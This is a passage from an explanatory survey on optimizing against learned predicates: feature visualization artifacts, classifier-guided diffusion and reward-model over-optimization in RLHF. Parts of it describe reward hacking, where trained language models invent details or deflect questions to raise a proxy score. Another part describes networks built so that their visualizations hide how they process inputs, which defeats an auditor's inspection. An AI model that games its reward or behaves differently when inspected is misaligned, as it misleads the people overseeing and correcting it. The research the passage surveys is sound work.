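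Olah and colleagues place feature visualization methods on a spectrum according to how strong a prior they use. With no prior, the search returns adversarial examples. With the strongest possible prior, it only picks photographs from the dataset, which also show whatever happens to accompany the feature. Learned priors give the most photorealistic images, but they make it unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

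Fel and colleagues measured part of this drawback on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The table gives the logit (the class score before the network converts it to a probability) and the FID (a distance between the generated images and photographs, where lower means more realistic).

| Search | Logit reached | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with random crops and noise | 5.1 | 208 |
| MACO with noise only | 8.2 | 299 |
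| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 325 |
| Fourier method with transformations | 3.2 | 259 |
| Fourier method without | 12.4 | 313 |

Relaxing the constraints within each method raised the score and made the images less realistic. The table also suggests that fixing the wave strengths does little on its own, since without random crops and noise, MACO's images were no closer to photographs by this measure than the Fourier method's.

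A method whose learned prior forces images to look natural will always score well on realism, whatever its images reveal about the network. Fel and colleagues therefore left methods with learned priors out of their comparison. They also concede that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature, such as the yellow line.

People can add a prior without noticing when they choose which images to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualization to a model of how the brain responds to video. For a brain area known to respond to faces, the run that produced the clearest face did not produce the highest activation, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection. This is sensible for illustration, but a researcher who expects a face and picks the clearest one has filtered the evidence to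 fit that expectation. The paper separately warns that using optimized extremes to infer what a brain region encodes risks relying on adversarial features.

### Recognizable images can mislead too

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how the networks process photographs. They built a circuit of six units around an output unit for feathers. One of the six is a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualization in progress. The two are easy to tell apart because a visualization starts from noise and never looks quite like a photograph. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the feather signal. Otherwise it passes on the signal of a unit that responds to donuts, so the visualization shows a donut. They did this to the whole output layer, and accuracy on ImageNet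 fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, the visualizations showed the Mona Lisa.

Visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, and Geirhos and colleagues' other method exploits this difference. They added filters that stay at zero until the activation exceeds what photographs produce. Visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change. Both methods require editing the network, so they are mainly a problem for an outside auditor who has to trust visualizations of a model that someone else trained.

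They then examined an unmodified network, Inception-V1. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. At every layer, they measured how similar the activations for visualizations were to those for photographs of the same class, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so the activations for a cat visualization were about as similar to those for a cat photograph as the activations for a pizza photograph were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

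Inception-V1, or GoogLeNet, is also the network that Olah and colleagues had visualized so successfully. So an image can look right to people and score highly even though the network processes it differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one method on the output layer of one network, but the test is easy to repeat on others. They also note that passing the test would not prove a visualization trustworthy.

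Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on every method that shows only the images that activate a unit most and least. Suppose you know exactly which images these are and what activations they produce. If the activations range from 0 to 1, you can guess 0.5 for any new image and be off by at most 0.5. No other way of predicting from the two images guarantees a smaller error, even if you know that the function computing the activation is a neural network trained in the usual way.

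Two warehouse models can have the same highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images even if one scores every ordinary photograph at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. You therefore can't tell from those images which model you have, or even whether ordinary photographs pass.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that a visualization is informative, but it may still be informative for most of the networks people train. A similar limit applies to photographs, because a finite set of them doesn't determine an arbitrary function. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm a hypothesis.

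### Robust classifiers

An adversarially robust classifier is trained on deliberately altered images so that small changes rarely flip its answer. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximized the class scores of such a network and got recognizable animals and objects without blurring, random transformations or a generator. Researchers have since used robust classifiers to steer image generators, as in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022).

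Santurkar and colleagues compared their images with those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. Their Inception Score, which is higher when a standard classifier labels the images confidently, was 259, against 233 for BigGAN and 332 for real photographs. Their FID was clearly worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Their explanation is that their samples are "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to fool other classifiers too, including the one that computes the Inception Score. That classifier is a learned predicate, so some of their advantage on that score may have come from false accepts.

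Starting from a blurry random image with the typical colors and layout of the class, and moving only a limited distance from it, also helped the search. The same search on an ordinary classifier usually changes an image imperceptibly, so most of the difference must still come from the network. Robust training puts the prior in the classifier instead of the search. The resulting image may therefore show fairly well what the robust network responds to, but it is weak evidence about an ordinary network trained on the same photographs. The robust network also labeled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

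### Patterns that predict but look like noise

Robust training discourages a network from using patterns that a small change can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these patterns carry real information. They define a feature as any function f that computes a number from an image. With the label y written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed small change to each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is non-robust.

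"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help a classifier predict the correct label. It tests this with a dataset whose labels look wrong. For example, a photograph of a dog was altered imperceptibly until a classifier output "cat", then stored with the label "cat". A new network was trained on thousands of such images and tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It could do better than chance only if the alterations contained patterns that also predict the correct labels of ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. It still reached 43.7% when all photographs of a class were given the same wrong label, so that learning to recognize the visible dog would lead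 to wrong answers.

According to Ilyas and colleagues, priors that make feature visualizations more interpretable hide features that the network uses, so explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless the network is trained differently.

The experiment shows that some adversarial patterns are predictive, but Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that others are not. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate the two by checking whether an altered image also changes the output of four more networks, trained identically from different random starts. They attribute the effect to features in the data if it does, and otherwise call it an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one set of weights. Bugs were fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes, the attacked network returned to the original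 label for 86% of the images chosen not to affect the other networks, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

Many of the smallest successful alterations were bugs, while larger ones mostly used features of the data. Crawford and colleagues tested only bounded changes to small images. Feature visualization changes images much more, so if the pattern holds there, many of its artifacts should be predictive features. In that case, the random transformations that Olah and colleagues use would remove mostly bugs and leave the non-robust features in place.

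People can sometimes see these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which calls for a theory of artifacts in deep learning, describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most images.

### What an artifact is evidence of

When the search produces an image that looks like static, the unit really does respond that strongly to it. The search's only fault is that it left the range of images the researcher was asking about. Researchers can check for this by running the search again with other starting points and priors, and by comparing the results with photographs that activate the unit strongly.

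The label a researcher gives a unit is sometimes wrong. Olah and colleagues show a unit whose optimized image looks like the top of a dog's head. When they optimized for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and color. Nobody trained this unit to detect anything in particular, so whether the spoon is a false accept depends entirely on the label. No simple label would fit another of their units, which responds to cats, foxes and cars.

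An output unit is different, because the training labels define what it should detect. A blue and orange pattern that scores as a starfish is therefore a false accept, and the artifact is evidence about the detector. If the artifact fools only one of several separately trained copies, retraining may remove it. If it fools them all, it probably comes from the data, and retraining on the same photographs will bring it back. Recognizable images can also reveal a detector's flaws. When Santurkar and colleagues used one of their robust classifiers to turn horses into zebras, they found that it relied on the background instead of the animal.

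How much such a fault matters depends on what the predicate is for. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found help classify ordinary photographs, so they may benefit a camera model that only sorts such photographs. They become a liability when a system optimizing against the model can produce them. An image generator controls every pixel, so it can produce nearly anything a visualization shows. A robot that can only move crates can't draw a checkerboard on the camera image, but it might well be able to put something yellow on the floor.

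## Classifier-guided diffusion

Most priors in feature visualization were hand-designed corrections such as blurring. A diffusion model is a stronger prior because it has learned what images look like from a large collection of photographs. Engineers add random noise to the photographs and train a network to predict that noise. To generate a picture, they run the process backward from an image of pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image x_t, and the sampler uses the estimate to compute the mean μ for a slightly cleaner image. It then draws that image, x_{t−1}, from a bell curve around μ with variance Σ. After a few hundred steps, the noise has become a new picture that resembles the training photographs.

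### The guidance step

A diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels might produce a dog, a lamp or a volcano. To get a picture of a chosen class y, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, train a separate classifier and use its gradient at every denoising step:

x_{t−1} ~ N(μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y|x_t), Σ).

N(m, Σ) is the bell curve with mean m and variance Σ, p(y|x_t) is the classifier's probability for class y, and s is the guidance scale. Each draw comes from the same bell curve as before, shifted in the direction that raises that probability.

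The formula follows from Bayes' rule, by which the density of pictures of class y is proportional to p(x) · p(y|x). The diffusion model supplies p(x) and the classifier supplies p(y|x). Over a small step, log p(y|x) is nearly a straight line. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line moves its center by Σ times the slope and leaves its width unchanged. Making the slope s times steeper is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power s, so the sampler aims at

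p(x) · p(y|x)^s.

Classifier guidance reaches this target only approximately. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* cites a proof that for scales other than 1, the guided steps do not generally correspond to a valid probability density.

The classifier's input is x_t, which is almost pure noise in the early steps, so a classifier trained only on clean photographs is of little use. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore train theirs on images with the same kinds of noise as the diffusion model's inputs. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of training in *GradCheck*, using synthetic pictures of four kinds of sports ball. A classifier trained on clean pictures got 99.2% of clean pictures right but only 26.65% of noisy ones, barely better than guessing. During guidance, its gradients at successive steps were almost perpendicular, as random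 directions in a high-dimensional space would be. A classifier trained on noisy pictures got 64.1% of them right, although the noisiest third had no visible structure.

### When a larger scale helped

If both models and every step were exact, a scale of 1 would produce exactly the right mix of images. Dhariwal and Nichol tried a scale of 1 on an ImageNet model that had never received class labels. The classifier gave the wanted classes a probability of around 50% for the finished images, but the images did not look like those classes. With 1,000 classes, 50% is a high score, so a filter that checked only whether the wanted class ranked first would probably have passed many of them. Raising the scale brought the probability to nearly 100%, and the images then matched their classes. For one breed of corgi, a scale of 1 gave unconvincing images, and a scale of 10 gave recognizable corgis.

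They also measured image quality for this model and for one trained with class labels. Besides FID and the Inception Score, the table gives precision (the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones) and recall (the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones).

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | Precision | Recall |
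|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Without labels, guidance at scale 1 was worse than no guidance, and scale 10 was much better than either, so more optimization against a learned predicate served the intent. With labels, scale 1 was already enough, and raising it to 10 doubled the FID while the Inception Score kept rising. The same scale can therefore help one generator and over-optimize another.

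The exponent explains part of the improvement. If two pictures are equally realistic, but the classifier rates one near 100% and the other at 50%, the sampler should produce the second half as often as the first at scale 1. At scale 10, it should produce the second about a thousandth as often, since 0.5^10 is 1/1,024. The exponent does not explain why so many pictures with middling scores were wrong. The denoising steps may have outweighed a weak classifier signal, a conflict that later work on guidance also reports.

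### Why the prior held

In feature visualization, an activation can grow without limit, so static can score higher than any photograph. In classifier guidance, the classifier contributes a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose the classifier gives an image of static a probability of 100% and a realistic corgi 95%. At a guidance scale of 10, the classifier favors the static by a factor of 1/0.95^10, or about 1.7. A good diffusion model favors the corgi by an astronomically larger factor, so the sampler should still almost never produce the static, and the classifier's gradient can only shift sampling among images that are plausible under the diffusion model.

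This also caps the search's density ratio, as in best-of-N selection. Suppose the warehouse trains a diffusion model on its own photographs and uses the camera model to guide it toward clear walkways. Half of the unguided pictures show clear walkways that the camera model rates at 0.95 or more. At guidance scale 10, these pictures keep at least 0.95^10, or about 60%, of their weight, so the total weight is at least about 0.3. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, any picture is at most about 3.3 times as likely as before. If 0.1% of unguided pictures show a worker whom the camera model misses, at most about 0.33% of guided ones do.

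For a class that makes up one in 1,000 pictures, the factor could be as high as about 1,700. It also grows with the scale. At a scale of 100, the warehouse's bound rises from 3.3 to about 340.

The calculation assumes that the sampler draws exactly from its target distribution. Real samplers don't, so the calculation explains why guidance can work but doesn't guarantee that it will. It also assumes that the prior stays fixed. Guidance meets this condition because it leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but retraining the generator on a learned reward changes the prior.

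A prior of this kind rules out static much better than it rules out realistic images that the classifier gets wrong. A worker in grey crouching beside a grey shelf is an ordinary warehouse photograph, so the prior does not rule it out, even if the classifier fails to detect the worker. *NatADiff* (2025) deliberately uses guidance toward a wrong class to make natural-looking images that classifiers misjudge.

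Increasing the scale reduced diversity. In the model without labels, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.44, and in the model with labels it fell to 0.32 at scale 10. The exponent favors pictures the classifier is most certain about, and many legitimate pictures are less clear. The warehouse would get many brightly lit, empty floors and few of the dim or cluttered ones it would most need to train a better camera model.

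### Whether guidance also fools the metrics

Dhariwal and Nichol say that they could raise the scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples. Their sample images support this, but their FID and Inception Score results are weaker evidence because both metrics are computed with a trained image classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that following a classifier's gradient during sampling resembles an adversarial attack on that classifier. They ask whether guidance improves the two metrics simply because it is adversarial against classifiers like the one used to compute them.

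The guiding classifier is not the network used to compute the metrics, so an attack on the first would have to transfer to the second. This is plausible, since the images of Nguyen and colleagues often fooled networks that were not used to generate them. The Inception Score is poor evidence even without an attack, because it is higher for images that are easy to classify, and guidance favors such images.

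Ho and Salimans tested the idea by removing the classifier. They trained one diffusion network both with and without class labels, by randomly withholding the label for a fraction of the training images. At sampling time, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the label c and once without it, and the sampler combines the estimates:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(x_t, c) − w · ε(x_t).

Here ε is the estimated noise and w is the guidance strength. Setting w = 0 gives ordinary sampling from a model conditioned on labels. A larger w pushes the image further toward whatever distinguishes images of the class from images in general.

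On 128×128 ImageNet images, with 256 sampling steps, a small amount of classifier-free guidance (w = 0.3) improved the FID from 7.27 to 2.43 and raised the Inception Score from 82 to 158. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance had reached an FID of 2.97 at this resolution. With w = 4, classifier-free guidance raised the Inception Score to 421 but worsened the FID to 21.53. It therefore produces the same trade-off between FID and Inception Score as classifier guidance, without using a classifier's gradient.

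The experiment with classifier-free guidance shows that the metrics can improve a great deal without a gradient attack, so a gain from guidance is not in itself a sign of one. But it does not measure how much of the gain from classifier guidance was adversarial. That share could be zero or substantial, and the results for classifier-free guidance would be the same either way.

Classifier-free guidance still optimizes against a learned quantity. If the two noise estimates were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of the implicit classifier that Bayes' rule derives from the diffusion model. Trained networks only approximate this, and Ho and Salimans note that the actual difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. The guidance weight w still amplifies errors in the two estimates, and strongly guided samples in their experiments had oversaturated colors.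 They also warn that the loss of diversity could be harmful where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

Classifier-free guidance has since become a standard tool. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that it improved the FID of one widely used model, DiT-XL/2, from 9.62 to 2.27. With classifier guidance, however, an engineer can add a new requirement without retraining the generator, so researchers still look for ways to keep its gradients from producing false accepts.

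### Adversarially trained classifiers

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* is motivated by the fact that guidance uses only a classifier's gradients, while the training loss depends only on the classifier's outputs at the training images. Two classifiers with the same accuracy and loss can therefore have completely different gradients.

The remedy is to train the classifier on attacked images. For each training photograph, the procedure adds the noise of a random diffusion step, then alters the noisy image with up to seven gradient steps, within a distance of 0.5, stopping as soon as the classifier mislabels it. The classifier is then trained to give the altered image its correct label. Because the attack follows the classifier's gradient, that gradient now affects the loss. The gradient also tends to show features that people recognize, as it does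 in other robust classifiers.

On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, the new classifier improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85 and precision from 0.78 to 0.82, while recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. It worked best at a scale of 1, compared with 0.5 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier.

Because the metrics were in doubt, the paper also reports a human evaluation of 200 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same class and random starting point, but one was guided by the adversarially trained classifier and the other by the ordinary one. Between 19 and 36 people judged each pair, either choosing the image that was more realistic and better matched the description or answering "Same". Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the adversarially trained classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. Among people who chose an image, the majority favored the adversarially trained classifier in 61.5% of pairs and the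 ordinary one in 31.5%. When a preference required more than 80% agreement, the shares fell to 21.5% and 8.5%, and most pairs had no winner.

People's preference is better evidence than a small gain in FID, since an attack on the metrics would not influence people. The preference is modest, though, and in some pairs the ordinary classifier gave better lighting, color and focus. The test compared only the two kinds of classifier guidance and did not include unguided or classifier-free images. The approach is still used, for example in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026).

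### Progressive guidance

Dinh, Liu and Xu (2023), in *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*, found false accepts despite the diffusion prior. The guiding classifier gave high confidence to some generated images of cats, leopards and tigers whose features looked wrong. Guidance toward the Brittany spaniel, a dog breed, also produced mostly close-ups of faces and few dogs in action.

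They trace both problems to a classifier's probabilities having to add up to 1. Raising the probability of "leopard" lowers the probabilities of "tiger" and "panther", which also suppresses the features that all three animals share. An image needs those features to look like an animal at all, but they don't help a classifier tell a leopard from a tiger.

Their method, progressive guidance, follows a weighted sum of the gradients for all classes, with larger weights for related ones. To find related classes, they had ChatGPT describe each class and used CLIP, a model that relates text and images, to compare the descriptions. The weights then shift toward the target class as the image becomes clearer. For a leopard, the starting weights were 0.0022 for leopard, 0.0016 for tiger and 0.0014 for panther. The weight for leopard was 0.36 halfway through and 0.99 at the end. The guidance toward "leopard"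 is therefore weak while the image is mostly noise and strong only when a cat-like body is already there. This schedule is essential, since leaving the weights at their starting values raised the FID from 5.16 to 73.10 in one test.

Dinh and colleagues measured false accepts by running the finished images through other pretrained classifiers and averaging how often these recognized the intended class. An image that exploits a quirk of the guiding classifier should fool fewer of the others. They tuned ordinary and progressive guidance to nearly equal FIDs before comparing them. The other classifiers recognized 79.65% of the images from ordinary guidance and 85.04% of those from progressive guidance.

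This test is also relevant to the question Ho and Salimans raised. In a second comparison, Dinh and colleagues combined guidance with EDS, a technique that strengthens weak gradients late in sampling.

| Method on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels | Recognized by other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance with EDS | 83.31% | 3.96 |
| Progressive guidance with EDS | 86.60% | 3.90 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 87.14% | 3.95 |

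The other classifiers recognized fewer images from ordinary classifier guidance than from classifier-free guidance, although the two methods had almost the same FID. This suggests that some of the classifier-guided images do exploit the guiding classifier and that FID doesn't detect this. However, the gap of about four points doesn't directly measure the number of false accepts. Some images may be correct but hard to classify, and separately trained networks share errors, so they may all accept a bad image.

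The gains in diversity were less consistent. Progressive guidance improved recall from 0.54 to 0.56 on small images without labels, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.49 on the larger images with labels. Generating 50,000 of the larger images took 341 GPU hours with classifier guidance, progressive or not, and 487 with classifier-free guidance, which runs the diffusion model twice per step. Dinh and colleagues say they have not solved the opposite failure, in which the diffusion model overrides the classifier and the image shows nothing of the requested class. The classifier gives these images low scores, so they can at least be detected.

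### Classifiers that never saw noise

An engineer who already has a good classifier would rather use it than train a new one on noisy images. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview, still says that the guiding classifier has to be trained from scratch alongside the diffusion model. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) explains that existing classifiers for crystals were trained on stable materials, so they misjudge noisy samples and the guidance "becomes erratic".

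Another approach is to subtract the diffusion model's noise estimate from x_t at each step, which gives a rough guess at the finished image. The classifier scores this guess, and the sampler computes how changing x_t would change the score. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this as one of the two usual ways to guide with an off-the-shelf classifier. The other is to take the gradient directly on the noisy image. *DiverAge* (2026) lists several methods that use the first approach, including FreeDoM and Universal Guidance.

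Denoising the image before classifying it brings it closer to the classifier's training images, but does not make the classifier's gradients reliable. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) reports a proof that guidance is more sensitive to adversarial gradients when the classifier has not been trained on noisy images.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, measured how much a classifier's gradient changes between neighboring steps. The gradient changed much less when computed on the cleaned image than on the noisy one, but still more than the gradient of a noise-trained classifier. They then averaged the gradients across steps, with each step keeping 99% of the previous average and adding 1% of the new gradient, so a pattern that appears at only one step has little effect.

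They tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with a classifier for the label "female". Guiding directly on the noisy images pushed the sampler so far off course that it produced no usable samples. With cleaning and averaging, the FID against real photographs of women reached 13.9, better than with the noise-trained classifier. On synthetic pictures of three kinds of sports ball, guidance raised the share of samples that the classifier recognized as baseballs from 29.63% to 91.05% and improved the FID against the dataset's baseball pictures from 155.19 to 18.52. The FID against the whole dataset worsened from 54.37 to 69.64, as expected when the sampler produces fewer of the other balls.

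The 91.05% comes from the same classifier that guided the sampler, so it cannot be used to detect false accepts. The improved FID for baseballs is more independent evidence, because a different network computes it. Relying on the guiding classifier's accuracy is a bigger problem in Vaeth and colleagues' test on larger portraits. That classifier recognized over 99% of 1,024 images as female, and the FID against real photographs of women improved by 7.52 points. But they also compared images generated from the same starting noise with and without guidance, and write that male faces were "slightly altered towards what the classifier believes are female features". The classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether people would agree with it about those faces, and the paper did not ask people.

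## Over-optimization of learned rewards

Classifier guidance leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so the generator still limits what the search can return. Chatbot developers usually retrain the generator instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a reward model to those preferences, and training adjusts the language model until its answers score highly. This often works as intended. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

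A reward model is a learned predicate without a threshold. Almost any answer could score a little higher, so training has no natural stopping point. As optimization continues, the learned score keeps rising, but the true quality of the answers rises to a peak and then falls. Over-optimization is optimization past that peak. One paper attributes the fall to a shift in the data. Training changes which answers the model gives, so the reward model has to extrapolate to answers it was never fitted to.

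### Replacing people with a gold model

Plotting the true result requires judging answers at every stage of training, which is expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

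They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model π and the starting model π₀:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is 0 if the two models behave identically. If π always gives one answer that π₀ gives 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues compute it directly as log n − (n − 1)/n.

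With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is 0 for the starting model and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score improves at first, and β determines how soon the losses offset the gains. The second formula fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

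Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. This tested the formula's predictions outside the range used to choose it, which is unusual for a fitted curve.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When the language model being optimized had 6 billion parameters, it gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

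### Where the peak lies

Suppose best-of-n selection against some proxy has the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2. The slope of R is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The peak is therefore at a KL divergence of d² = 6.25, or the best of about 1,400 answers, where the gold score is α²/(4β) = 1.25.

| Candidates n | KL divergence | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
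| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is nearly flat around the peak. The first 100 candidates give 94% of the possible gain, and going on to 60,000 loses less than a tenth of it. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates, so with these numbers over-optimization by best-of-n mostly wastes computing time.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much farther from its starting point than best-of-n can. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. The slope of R is α − β · log d − β, so R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, again invented, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4, where the gold score is β · d, or about 1.1. At d = e³, or about 20, the whole gain has disappeared. Training can reach that point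 without drawing more candidates per prompt, because each update starts from the model that the last one produced.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, though, because a model can change a lot in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal. When plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

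The fall also rules out the simplest account of the error, independent and normally distributed noise, because such noise would slow the gain but never reverse it. Heavy-tailed error could bring the gain back to zero, but it doesn't explain why a model ends up worse than it began. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers outside the proxy's training data. In ordinary data, for example, longer answers may always be better, so the proxy learns to reward length, and training then keeps making answers longer after the extra length stops helping.

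### What a gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues list the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" for different numbers of candidates. The winner among 10 candidates was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The winner among 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The winner among 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

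The gold model scored the pothole highest of the three answers, though anyone who knows the riddle would pick the sponge. Gao and colleagues warn that single questions are much noisier than their averages, so this example is only weak evidence about the curves, but it does show that the gold model is also a learned predicate that makes errors. The experiment can measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want, or how far people's choices while labeling depart from what they want on reflection. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

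A gold model that shares errors with the proxies will also make over-optimization look milder than it is. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found signs of this by evaluating the same optimized models with both a large reward model trained on the same human preferences as the proxies and a general language model not trained on those preferences. Over-optimization looked worse when the language model was the judge.

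The labels in the original experiment were also cleaner than human ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, note that human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time, and they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate this. The gold score still rose and then fell. The same pattern appears in methods that train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the peak is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

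### Equal accuracy, different results

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, and found weak evidence for this. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) casts doubt on the idea by modeling a proxy as a function of the gold score and finding that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the best outputs.

For instance, let the gold quality of answers be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two proxies rank every answer in the better half above every answer in the worse half, but the first reverses the order within the better half and the second reverses the order within the worse half. Each gets 25% of all pairs wrong, so they have the same accuracy on random pairs. But the first proxy gives its highest score to an answer of quality 0.5, which is only average, while the second gives its highest score to the best answer,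 so unlimited optimization against the second does no harm.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that real reward models with similar accuracy can disagree about which answers are best. They trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, varying only the random seeds. Within a group, accuracy on held-out data differed by about a percentage point at most. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. The disagreement grew as reinforcement learning went on.

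The flaws a language model learns can also depend on the proxy it is trained against. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared two proxy reward models of matched accuracy, neither of which checked facts. One gave high scores to confident details, and the language models trained on it invented details about nonexistent things in 97 to 100% of test questions. The other gave high scores to displays of diligence, and the language models trained on it deflected 67 to 98% of factual questions. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score came without a corresponding gain in gold score. The gold score leveled off instead of falling, so a team looking only for a decline would have missed most of the problem.

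### Penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty lowers the reward for every answer that the optimized model gives more often than the starting model did:

reward = r(y) − λ · log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Averaged over answers, the second term is λ times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues varied λ and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping it by hand. At any given distance, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They say this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

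Coste and colleagues found that a penalty could prevent over-optimization by itself, but only with λ at 0.2, which considerably reduced performance. One would expect this from a method that works by stopping early, since it prevents possible gains as well as losses.

Stopping early is only useful if engineers know when to stop, and the learned score can't tell them because it is still rising at the peak. They can pay people to rate samples during training, or they can try to predict the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a model should move, given the number of comparisons M behind its reward model. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows like

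√min(log M, K),

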